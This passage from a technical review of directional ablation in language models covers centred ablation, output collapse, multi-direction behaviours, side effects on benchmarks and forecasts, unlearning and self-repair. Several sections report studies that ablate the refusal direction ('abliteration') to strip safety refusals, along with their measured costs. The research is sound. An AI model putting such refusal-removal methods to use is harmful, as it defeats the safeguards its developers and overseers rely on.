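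| Plain ablation | (7.5, −4.3) | (7.5, −4.3) |
| Ablation with offset | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Centred ablation | (10, 0) | (12, 0) |

Plain ablation turns the ordinary average by 30 degrees, while the other two edits don't change it. After centred ablation, the averages are (10, 0) and (12, 0), which differ only in length. The final rescaling removes that difference, so both lead to the same scores.

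The two corrections treat individual states differently. An ordinary state of (14, 0) points the same way as the average but is longer, and its component along r is 7. The offset edit reduces this component to 5, which moves the state to (13, −1.7) and slightly changes its direction. Centred ablation leaves the state at (14, 0).

To measure the effect on ordinary requests, Dang and Ngo gave the models 100 everyday instructions and counted an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50% similar to the original. The table shows the percentage of answers rewritten for five of the eight models.

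| Model | Overlap | Plain ablation | With offset | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 32.8 |

Centring helps where the overlap is large. It reduced the share of rewritten answers in Llama-3.2-3B from 44% to 26%. In Gemma-2-9B, it also cut the share of collapsed outputs from 50% to 1% on requests that the intact model usually refuses. Overlap does not explain all of the rewriting. Qwen2.5-0.5B has almost no overlap, but the edits still changed about 60% of its answers, perhaps because one different word early on can change the rest of an answer.

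The offset also reduced collapse in Gemma-2-9B to 1%, but it rewrote far more ordinary answers than centring did in the last three models. This may be partly because Dang and Ngo estimated the offset from the last token of each prompt, and the average component was different on the tokens the models generated. They also applied it after the last layer, whereas Marshall and colleagues edited a layer near the middle. The comparison therefore does not test the original method.

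The formula holds only for edits made after the last layer, where only the rescaling and the unembedding follow. If the edit comes earlier, as in Jalal-Kamali's ablation at all 80 layers, attention and feed-forward blocks transform its effects in ways that no such formula captures. Distance from the origin can also cause trouble with these earlier edits, as it did in the RWKV model, but the collapse index can't predict how much.

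### Behaviours spread over a whole text

The first few words of a response may settle whether a model asks a clarifying question, but emotional tone depends on choices throughout a text. Dang and Ngo tested ablation on stories whose main character was happy, sad, angry or afraid. To find each emotion's direction, they took stories that convey the emotion without naming it and compared them with stories that convey the other three. A language model then judged which emotion the main character felt in each edited story.

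The table gives averages over three models and three emotions (excluding anger), with 40 stories for each combination. Judged emotion is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge recognised the intended emotion.

| Strength | Emotion words, plain | Judged emotion, plain | Emotion words, centred | Judged emotion, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −1.1 | −24% | −3.6 |
| 2 | −26% | −10.6 | −43% | −10.8 |
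| 3 | +470% | −21.4 | −60% | −19.2 |

Centred ablation at triple strength removed most of the emotional vocabulary, but the judge usually still recognised the emotion. The same edit rewrote 53–62% of answers to unrelated requests. The 470% rise under plain ablation came from Gemma-2-9B, which got stuck repeating emotional words.

The edit failed completely on anger. The angry direction mostly promoted closing quotation marks after a question mark or exclamation mark, because the characters in these stories shouted. Ablating it removed the shouted dialogue, but the models described the anger in the narration instead. In Qwen2.5-7B, angry words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per 100 words.

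These edits acted only after the last layer, where they can suppress words but cannot change the earlier computation that determines what the story is about. Ablation in the middle of the network might remove more of the emotion, but this was not tested. The judge was only 66% accurate on labelled stories, so the changes of a few points at normal strength may be noise.

### Behaviours that involve several directions

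When several directions can each produce a behaviour on their own, ablating one of them fails because the others still produce it. If the behaviour requires all of them together, ablating any one removes it.

Judgements of simple facts seem closer to the second kind. Yu and colleagues found single directions whose ablation reversed nearly all truthful answers, then searched for up to five perpendicular directions that each have this effect. These directions and all their sums with positive weights form a cone. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating random directions from a five-dimensional cone reversed every answer. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating random directions reversed 100% of answers with a two-dimensional cone but 27% with a five-dimensional one, so the larger cone included directions that had little effect.

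These results support Barez and colleagues' caution that more than one direction may control a behaviour, although some of the directions may only make the word "Yes" or "No" more likely.

Yu and colleagues also report that the difference in means is related only to the first direction in each cone, with cosines of around 0.000000001 to the others. Random directions in Gemma-2-9B would typically have cosines of about 0.02, so values this close to zero probably come from how the search constructs the cone. They don't show that the difference in means misses four independently discovered parts of truth. Using the same method, Yu and colleagues found no useful cone for sentiment, and ablating one candidate direction for toxicity made the text unintelligible.

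In other cases the direction of a behaviour changes with the context, as in the clusters of states that Abdullaev and colleagues describe. They point out that shifting every state by the difference in means is the least disruptive way to turn one group of states into another only if the groups have the same shape. Their method therefore computes a shift for each cluster and blends the shifts according to how close a state is to each cluster.

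Suppose a behaviour shifts the states for travel questions by (4, 0) and those for cooking questions by (0, 4). With equally many of each, the average shift is (2, 2), so r is (0.71, 0.71). After ablation, the shift is (2, −2) for travel questions and (−2, 2) for cooking questions. These cancel in the overall average, which is all that ablation guarantees. Within each kind of question, half of the squared distance remains, so a model that distinguishes travel from cooking can still detect when the behaviour is due.

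Researchers can look for warning signs before editing a model, although the evidence comes from steering, which adds directions rather than removing them. Braun found that steering worked more reliably when the examples with and without a behaviour were well separated along the direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the distance between the two groups' means and how well steering worked. Both findings can be true because separation depends on the spread within each group as well as that distance. A gap of 4 separates two groups clearly if individual states vary by 1, but hardly at all if they vary by 10.

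### Why more strength or more directions may not help

When an ablation has little effect, an obvious response is to increase its strength s:

x' = x − s(r·x)r

This leaves a component of (1 − s)(r·x). A strength of 1 removes the component, and any other value leaves some of the information. At s = 1.5, the components of 5 and 9 from the earlier example become −2.5 and −4.5, so the two kinds of state differ again, but in reverse order. In the example with travel and cooking, a strength of 2 turns the travel shift of (4, 0) into (0, −4), which has the same length.

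Increasing the strength also doesn't affect the parts of a behaviour that lie in other directions, and it changes ordinary text more. After the last layer, doubling s doubles the footprint's change to the relative scores in every context. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of collapsed outputs under plain ablation rose from 1% at half strength to 50% at full strength and 83% at a strength of 1.25.

Removing more directions can reach parts of the behaviour that one direction misses, but it also removes more unrelated information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in a layer of Pythia-160M. On a task that requires telling odd from even counts, removing the relevant directions cut performance by 71%, compared with 2% for random directions. On a task with nested brackets, removing random directions cut performance by 42%. A drop in performance after such a large edit may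 therefore have little to do with the behaviour.

In 12 of 16 tests across tasks and models, a probe could still read the information after the researchers had removed as many directions as their limit allowed. The extreme case is in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), where the stream has only 64 dimensions, so removing 64 directions sets the whole stream to zero, whether the researchers chose them carefully or at random.

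The probe that measures what remains also has to be trained on the edited states. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed sets of directions associated with the language of maths problems. A probe trained on the original states then largely failed to identify the language, but one trained on the edited states succeeded. Using only the first probe would have made the edit look successful.

### When judges misread broken text

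Researchers usually rely on automatic judges to label thousands of outputs, but these judges can produce confident labels for meaningless text. Dang and Ngo used two standard harmfulness classifiers. Their labels largely matched on fluent outputs, but on 120 collapsed outputs from Gemma-2-9B, one classifier labelled 1.7% as harmful and the other 98.3%.

With the second classifier, plain ablation seemed 46 points more effective than centred ablation. But half of plain ablation's outputs had collapsed into useless text, and the difference disappeared when Dang and Ngo counted collapsed outputs as failures.

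The definition of the behaviour can have the same effect. A judge who looks only for clarifying questions would count a page of repeated words as a successful removal, but a judge using Jalal-Kamali's broader label "derail" would count it as a failure. Counting words is no more reliable, as Gemma's loops of emotional vocabulary show.

Dang and Ngo detect collapse by compressing each output with ordinary software. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so they count an output of at least 200 bytes as collapsed if it compresses to less than a fifth of its length. Normal prose of that length compresses to 40–60%. The test would probably miss the RWKV model's jumble, because random characters compress poorly. Measuring the text's probability under the intact model could catch that case, and reading a sample of outputs would catch both repetition and jumble.

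The table lists the main symptoms with their likely causes and a check for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour continues and states still have a component along r | The edit missed a matrix, layer or token position | Measure the component at every layer during generation |
| The behaviour continues although the component is gone | Other directions produce it, or r only separates the examples | Train a new probe on the edited states |
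| Nothing changes, but the behaviour was rare to begin with | There was little to remove | Count how often the intact model shows it |
| The edit works for some kinds of request only | The behaviour has a different direction in each context | Compute r separately for each kind and compare the cosines |
| Typical words disappear but the tone remains | The behaviour is spread over the whole text | Compare word counts with judgements of complete texts |
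| Many ordinary answers change | r overlaps with the average ordinary state | Compute the overlap and repeat the test with the centred direction |
| The model repeats a few tokens | The edit outweighs the model's own scores | Halve the strength; after the last layer, compute the collapse index |
| The text is a jumble, or perplexity rises on all text | Zero is far from the usual component, or the edit damages the first token | Add the offset, then leave the first token unedited |
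| Two judges disagree sharply | They treat broken text differently | Score fluent and broken outputs separately |

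## Damage to other abilities and dispositions

An ablation can remove a behaviour, leave the text fluent, and still make the model worse at something else. It deletes everything a state contains along r, including any contribution from unrelated features. Masking has a similar problem when neurons serve several domains. For example, when Armstrong and colleagues switched off code neurons, the models got worse at maths.

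### How much of another feature an ablation removes

Suppose some other feature, such as the formality of the text, has the unit direction u, and let c = u·r be its cosine with r. A state with an amount a of this feature contains the vector au. Ablation subtracts the part of it that lies along r and leaves

a(u − cr)

To see how much of the feature remains, we take the dot product with u. Since u·u = 1 and u·r = c, the result is

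a(1 − c²)

The feature therefore keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its own component, which is 0.99 when the cosine c is 0.1, 0.75 when it is 0.5 and 0.36 when it is 0.8. The sign of c makes no difference. In the earlier colour plane, red and blue kept three-quarters of their readings because the cosines were −0.5.

Because the cosine is squared, a small overlap causes little loss. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for a compliant persona was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Ablating either direction would therefore remove 3% of the other in the Llama model and 8% in the Qwen model. With a random direction, the cosines were about 0.02 and −0.03, which corresponds to a loss of at most 0.1%.

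If features pointed in random directions, the average c² would be 1 divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.02% in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Ablation should therefore barely affect most features and mainly damage the few whose directions lie close to r.

### When later layers would notice

The loss matters only if later layers use the part that was removed. Ablation doesn't change the input of a neuron whose input weights are perpendicular to r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and the state is one unit of u = (0.5, 0.87), ablation reduces the state's component along u by a quarter, so a neuron with weights u receives 0.75 instead of 1. A neuron with weights (0, 1) still receives 0.87.

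The drop can also be much larger than expected from 1 − c². If the state also contains three units of r, the behaviour adds 1.5 to the first neuron's input, so the neuron receives 2.5 before the ablation and 0.75 afterwards. Training may have adjusted the neuron to the higher value.

A weaker input does not always change the output, but a moderate loss can silence a neuron. For example, a ReLU neuron that subtracts 0.8 from its input outputs 0.2 when the input is 1 and nothing when it is 0.75. A neuron with a lower threshold would only respond less. Layer normalisation doesn't repair the loss because it rescales the whole state, which leaves the feature just as weak relative to the others.

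At the last step, the model's choice depends on the gap between the answers' scores. Suppose the right answer's score comes entirely from the feature, and the best wrong answer scores 4. If the right answer starts at 10 and loses a quarter of its score, it falls to 7.5 and the model still chooses it. If it starts at 5, the same loss takes it to 3.75 and the model switches to the wrong answer. Damage should therefore appear first in close decisions, and a test made up of easy questions may miss it.

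### Why a low cosine is weak reassurance

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tested whether an edit is safe when its direction r has low cosines with the directions of other behaviours. It added one behaviour's direction at a time and had a judge model score the responses for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. In three models, 33–50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

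The cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several refined measures explained 23%. One reason is that cosine is symmetric, while the effects often were not. In Gemma-3-4B, pushing the model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but pushing it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where both were significant.

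These experiments added directions instead of removing them, but the objection also applies to 1 − c², which is the same whichever of the two directions one ablates. The formula describes the state at the point of the edit, but later blocks transform the change and may amplify a small loss or be unaffected by a large one.

The same study made better predictions by estimating how the layers after the intervention change the direction. The researchers used ordinary text to learn a linear map that predicts the model's state a few layers higher from its state at the intervention layer. They passed each direction through this map and measured the result with a probe for every other behaviour. Among the tenth of pairs with the strongest predicted effects, predictions about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease were right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the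 more common sign. Someone editing a model could use these predictions to decide what to test, but nobody has checked them on ablation and they are too rough to replace the tests.

### Short multiple-choice tests

Most of the available measurements come from models in which researchers had ablated refusal. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, gave six such models 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and limited each answer to four tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions the intact models answered correctly and the change, in percentage points, after ablating the refusal direction or, as a control, a random direction.

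| Model | Intact | Change, refusal direction | Change, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Four scores rose slightly and two fell. The largest change was a loss of 2.1 points in Qwen3-32B, where the random direction made almost no difference.

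That 2.1-point loss could be noise, depending on how many individual answers changed, and the totals don't include that number. The standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of answers that changed. If 40 answers went from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right, the standard error would be √59, or about 7.7 questions, and the net loss of 21 questions would be 2.7 standard errors. If 200 answers got worse and 179 got better, the standard error would be 19.5 questions and the loss could easily be chance. But the edit would then have changed more than a third of the answers, which is a large side effect in itself.

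The same study also found that ablation can cause damage that MMLU scores barely reflect. Nguyen and colleagues asked the models whether they had meant to give an earlier response. The model had written some of these responses in full, and the researchers had supplied the opening words of the others. The intact Llama-3.1-8B said it had meant to give the responses it wrote in full 27.6 percentage points more often than the others. Ablating a random direction reduced this gap to 10.9 points, averaged over ten directions. In Qwen3-14B, the gap went from 41.8 to −3.1 points, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points.

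Ablating a random direction removes very little from the stream, so an effect of this size is surprising, and the paper does not explain it. The edited copies may have differed from the originals in some other way. Whatever the cause, the models' behaviour changed even though their MMLU scores stayed nearly constant.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of them before and after ablating refusal, on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5–30% in relative terms.

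A relative loss is a share of the original score, so a fall of 10 points, from 50% to 40% correct, is a relative loss of 20%. The largest relative loss on MMLU was 2.8%, and most of the losses on reasoning were clearly larger.

Qwen3-8B is the only model in both studies. Its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points after ablation, but at least one of its three reasoning scores must have fallen, because only two reasoning scores in total did not. The ablated directions differed between the studies, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

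Ablation could do more damage on problems with longer solutions, because small losses at each step compound. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and the intact model gets each step right 99% of the time. It solves 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the problems. If ablation lowers the rate per step to 98.5%, the model solves 47%, a relative loss of 22%. On a test with one step per question, its score would fall by only half a percentage point. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the losses may grow more slowly than this.

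MMLU with a four-token limit is close to such a one-step test. The model only has to score the right letter above the other three, so an edit that shifts all four scores equally has no effect. In a long chain of thought, the ablation acts on thousands of generated tokens, and each altered token becomes part of the input for later ones.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how often models ran out of tokens before finishing their reasoning, using a set of requests that all four models normally refuse. The rate was 0.3–2.4% before the edit and 2.4–4.1% after the version of the edit used for the benchmarks. With another version, it was 39.9% in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and some of the unfinished texts were endless loops or gibberish. They state that the rate rose in every model, but their own figures show small decreases in two models with that second version.

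If unfinished reasoning was about as common on the benchmarks as on those requests, it would explain only a small part of the losses. But it could have been more common on the benchmarks, because mathematics problems may require longer chains of thought. Anyone who edits a model should report wrong answers and unfinished ones separately.

Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that refusal and general ability partly overlap in these models. They report no random-direction control for the benchmarks, so some of the harm may come from editing the models, whichever direction is removed. A further test could run the same edited model on the same questions with and without reasoning, then repeat both runs with random directions. This would show how much the length of the reasoning and the choice of direction each matter.

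### Stock forecasts as a test of disposition

Benchmarks have right answers, so they measure what a model can do. They don't measure its inclinations, such as how optimistic it is when the evidence is unclear. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested inclinations with stock forecasts. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for removing refusals by ablation.)

Fafuła had each model play the research director of an investment fund and predict whether a stock would rise or fall, based on reports from four analysts and the transcript of a debate. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks from March to July 2026. Each model made five forecasts per company per week, or 5,400 in total. The four models were an intact and an edited version each of Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and together they made 21,600 forecasts. The same outside publisher had made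 both edited versions.

This task suits the purpose because weekly price movements are close to a coin flip. No model can do well through skill, so a consistent difference between two versions reflects an inclination. The intact models also never refused to make a forecast, so ablation had no refusals to remove. The table shows how the edited versions differed from the intact ones, with 95% confidence intervals for the main result.

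| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Upward forecasts (percentage points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence (scale from 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Forecasts for one week only (percentage points) | −0.24 | −42.0 |
| Length of the model's self-criticism (words) | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

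Both edited models predicted rises more often than the originals. The market rose over the period, but both versions of each model were given the same reports, so the rise alone can't explain the difference. In weeks when the market fell, the difference was still 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen. It also appeared among both large and medium-sized companies. Fafuła calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole weeks, because forecasts made in the same week depend on the same news.

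The edited models were no better at forecasting. None of the four beat holding the stocks. The edited Gemma earned more than the intact one in rising weeks and less in falling weeks, as expected of a model that bets on rises more often.

Qwen's stated confidence clearly rose. Gemma's average hardly changed, but the share of its forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. This did not make Gemma's decisions less stable, since the five forecasts for a company and week agreed in 91–95% of cases in all four models. A model's stated confidence can therefore change without a matching change in its behaviour.

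A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. All outputs had the required format, and Qwen scored the same before and after on every instruction-following check. But Gemma became slightly less likely to name a concrete event that would change its forecast, doing so in 85% of forecasts, down from 95%.

#### How far the result can be trusted

Fafuła registered three predictions before the main experiment. Only the first, that there would be more upward forecasts, came true as stated. The second was that the intact models would more often report a confidence of 0.45 or less. This test failed because such values made up at most 0.2% of each model's forecasts. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold later, and at that threshold Gemma moved in the opposite direction to the prediction.

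The third prediction was that the edited models would express less doubt in their self-criticism. Fafuła was supposed to choose the list of doubt words before the run but chose it afterwards, and therefore calls this result exploratory. Words of uncertainty became rarer in both models, but the edited Gemma expressed more doubt if words like "although" also count.

Two technical faults produced misleading results during the work. The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges the instructions and the user's text into the form the model expects. The template enclosed the instructions in brackets and turned their line breaks into visible codes, so the edited model received a garbled prompt while the intact model received a clean one. Any difference between the two models could have been mistaken for an effect of the ablation. Fafuła found the fault by comparing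 the prompts token by token, discarded the run and repeated it with the correct template.

The other fault affected an earlier pilot, which used different software to compress the two versions of the model. In that pilot, the edited version seemed to no longer express doubt. In the comparison without this fault, Gemma's stated confidence fell after the edit.

The study is a draft by a single independent researcher and covers one task, one language (Polish) and one role for the model. It has no random-direction control, and the publisher of the edited models has not fully disclosed how it edited them. Fafuła concludes that the same operation had opposite effects on confidence because the two original models differ. That may be right, but the publisher could also have edited the two models differently.

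Optimism could still be related to the ablated direction even though there were no refusals. A state can have a component along a refusal direction that is too small to cause a refusal, and that component might represent caution more generally. If so, removing it would also make the model less cautious about stocks. Fafuła suggests comparing the refusal direction with a direction for optimism, and notes that the models may have become more positive about everything. Questions unrelated to finance would test this.

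There is good evidence that these two edited models forecast differently from their originals. The evidence that removing one direction caused the difference is weaker, and the evidence that ablating another behaviour would have a similar effect is weaker still.

### An experiment that varied the overlap

The studies so far compare a model with its edited version, so they can't show whether overlap causes the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained models with different amounts of overlap and then removed the same knowledge from each.

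The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They used a special procedure for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, with a different share for each model. During those steps, biology articles changed only the reserved parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved parts were off, so the model had to learn to work without those parts. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

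Three measures confirmed that the models' final states for biology and other topics moved further apart as this share grew, mostly between 40% and 60%. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods, which retrain a model so that it loses chosen knowledge:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology texts while lowering it on other texts.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the internal states for biology texts towards random directions and holds the states for other texts in place.
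- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on other texts while moving the weights away from their original values.

To compare the models fairly, Wybitul and colleagues looked at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under WGA and RMU, the loss on other topics had by then risen about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated ones. Under WDR it had risen about 1.3 times as much, and the differences were within the margin of error. The model with 20% special training was an exception to the trend under RMU, as it did about as well as the most separated ones.

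Unlearning did more damage in subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than in distant ones. The unlearning methods used no texts from these subjects, so nothing protected them. More separation still reduced the damage under WGA and WDR, but the results for RMU were unclear.

The researchers acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the overlap. But the texts and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the differences between the models' results. Earlier studies could not rule out either explanation.

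The three methods adjust many weights over many steps, and all use the other texts to limit the damage. Directional ablation instead applies a fixed formula that does not account for other abilities, so the factor of four does not carry over to it. The study also measured the distance between whole groups of states, not the cosine between two directions.

The damage probably depends on the model as well as on the method in other settings too. An ablation that is harmless in one model could harm another that stores the same abilities with more overlap. The damage to neighbouring subjects is also a reason to test whatever is closest to the removed behaviour. One could check both ideas by ablating a biology direction in each of the six models and measuring the loss on chemistry, history and other topics.

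### Tests to run before and after an edit

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a starting point for a set of tests. The study compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including steering, prompting and further training, in two Gemma 2 models. Besides the intended change, it measured fluency, relevance to the request, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and responses to harmful requests.

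Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering. Any steering method with a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt also had larger side effects overall. Some weak interventions raised scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, so side effects can include improvements.

The damage was often worse in languages other than English. In the smaller model, adding the difference in means lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26 in English, on scales from 0 to 2. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, it lowered them by an average of 0.61 and 0.58, although the intended effect was equally strong. Yang and colleagues tested methods that add or induce something, so the amount of damage may differ for ablation, but the same tests apply.

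For an editor who wants to remove clarifying questions, for example, the work before the edit would be:

1. Choose the tests, the thresholds and any word lists, and write them down before looking at results from the edited model.
2. Compute the cosines between r and the directions of related behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty. High values show where to look first, but low values are no reason to skip a test.
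3. Run the intact model on all the tests and keep every answer, so that later comparisons can be made question by question.
4. Check that both versions will receive identical tokens and use the same numerical precision and sampling settings.

After the edit, the same tests should cover:

1. Knowledge, with a short multiple-choice test. Count the answers that changed in each direction as well as the total score.
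2. Long reasoning in mathematics and science, with unfinished answers counted separately.
3. Instruction following, fluency and the length of responses. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, a single pattern, from terse to elaborate, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects.
4. Abilities close to the removed behaviour. Given the request "Book me a flight", does the edited model say that the destination is missing, or does it invent one? Can it still write interview questions when a user asks for them?
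5. Judgements without a clear right answer, such as forecasts, together with the confidence the model states and how often it repeats the same decision.
6. Safety, including bias, truthfulness and responses to harmful requests.
7. A sample of all these tests in every language that users are likely to write in.

The editor should repeat the tests with several random directions, and with an unrelated direction along which ordinary states have as large a component as they do along r. If the unrelated direction does as much harm as r, the harm comes from the size of the edit. The editor should also test the intact model with an instruction not to ask clarifying questions. If the instruction works as well as the edit and changes less, there is little reason to edit the model.

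## Why a removed capability may still be there

An edited model that fails a test of a skill may have lost the skill or only stopped displaying it. Suppose someone asks a model for the German word for "sun", and it gives "Sonne" a score of 12 and "Mond", which means "moon", a score of 7. An edit after the last layer subtracts 5 from the score for "Sonne", so both words become equally likely. The layers before the edit still compute the right answer, and adding the 5 back restores the old behaviour. Even with the edit in place, the model would probably still translate "Die Sonne scheint" into English.

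Directional ablation suppresses a skill rather than deleting it, which would require removing the information in the weights that the skill depends on. When a model learned the material from particular texts, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets the standard that the edited model should behave like one trained from scratch without those texts. Directional ablation with hooks leaves all the weights unchanged, so it can only suppress the skill. Weight orthogonalisation does change the weights, but it erases only what each output matrix writes along one direction.

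### Self-repair

A capability can also survive because other components compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output, multiplied by the unembedding, adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far ablating the layer lowers that score. In a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also disturbs later layers that use the output.

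In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its outputs on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then raised the score of the original answer more than it had before. Some later feed-forward blocks, which had been lowering that score, now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to develop such backups.

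Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

Layer normalisation causes part of this without any other component responding. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the final rescaling to a standard length enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the lengths before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, then

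change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in length offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda put the share due to normalisation at around 30%. They treat this as a rough indication, describing it in some places as a share of self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect.

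Their other mechanism involves erasure neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons accounted for much of this erasure. In Llama-7B, whose feed-forward blocks have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved and the amount of self-repair varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

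### Opposition that exists before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that an ablation has a dose. An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, so it can't distinguish a unit that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal's strength.

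They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) had a large influence on the verdict. Giving them their activations from the opposite statement cut the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verdicts by 53–57%. The researchers then set each core neuron to

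activation = m + λ(a − m)

where a is its usual activation on the statement and m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the opposite statement. At λ = 1 nothing changes. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it signals the opposite verdict.

At each value of λ, the researchers measured how much 81 later units, such as neurons, contributed to the right verdict. To do so, they gave a unit its activation from the opposite statement and recorded how far the gap between the scores fell. They fitted a straight line to the results for each unit:

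contribution = own + γλ

An invented unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model (λ = 1), so it works against the right verdict. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1, where the core pushes towards the wrong verdict and opposing it helps. Someone who compared only λ = 1 and λ = 0 might conclude that the unit had become a backup, although its response to the core had not changed.

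Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, making them counterweights to the core, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights more closely matched the core's output vector (rank correlations of 0.55–0.82), so the intact model's weights partly predict the size of the response.

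The same scale gives another reason to distrust zero as a substitute value, because setting a neuron to zero can reverse or strengthen its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so m is 2. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −2 for the true statement, which pushes towards "false" more strongly than the false statement itself does. For the false statement, it corresponds to λ = 2, which strengthens the correct signal.

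In this experiment, layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because removing a whole head usually shortens the residual stream vector, while replacing one neuron's activation with another normal value doesn't necessarily do so.

The results are good evidence that some apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that all of it is. At λ = 0 the core contains no information about the verdict, so anything a unit contributes there must come by another route, and some of these units could be real backups. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. The main experiment covers one task and one token position, although seven of the ten attention heads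 tested in GPT-2 on a different task followed the same kind of line. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and no longer follow the straight line. The results also don't explain why training produces units that work against a correct answer.

### Importance scores from ablation

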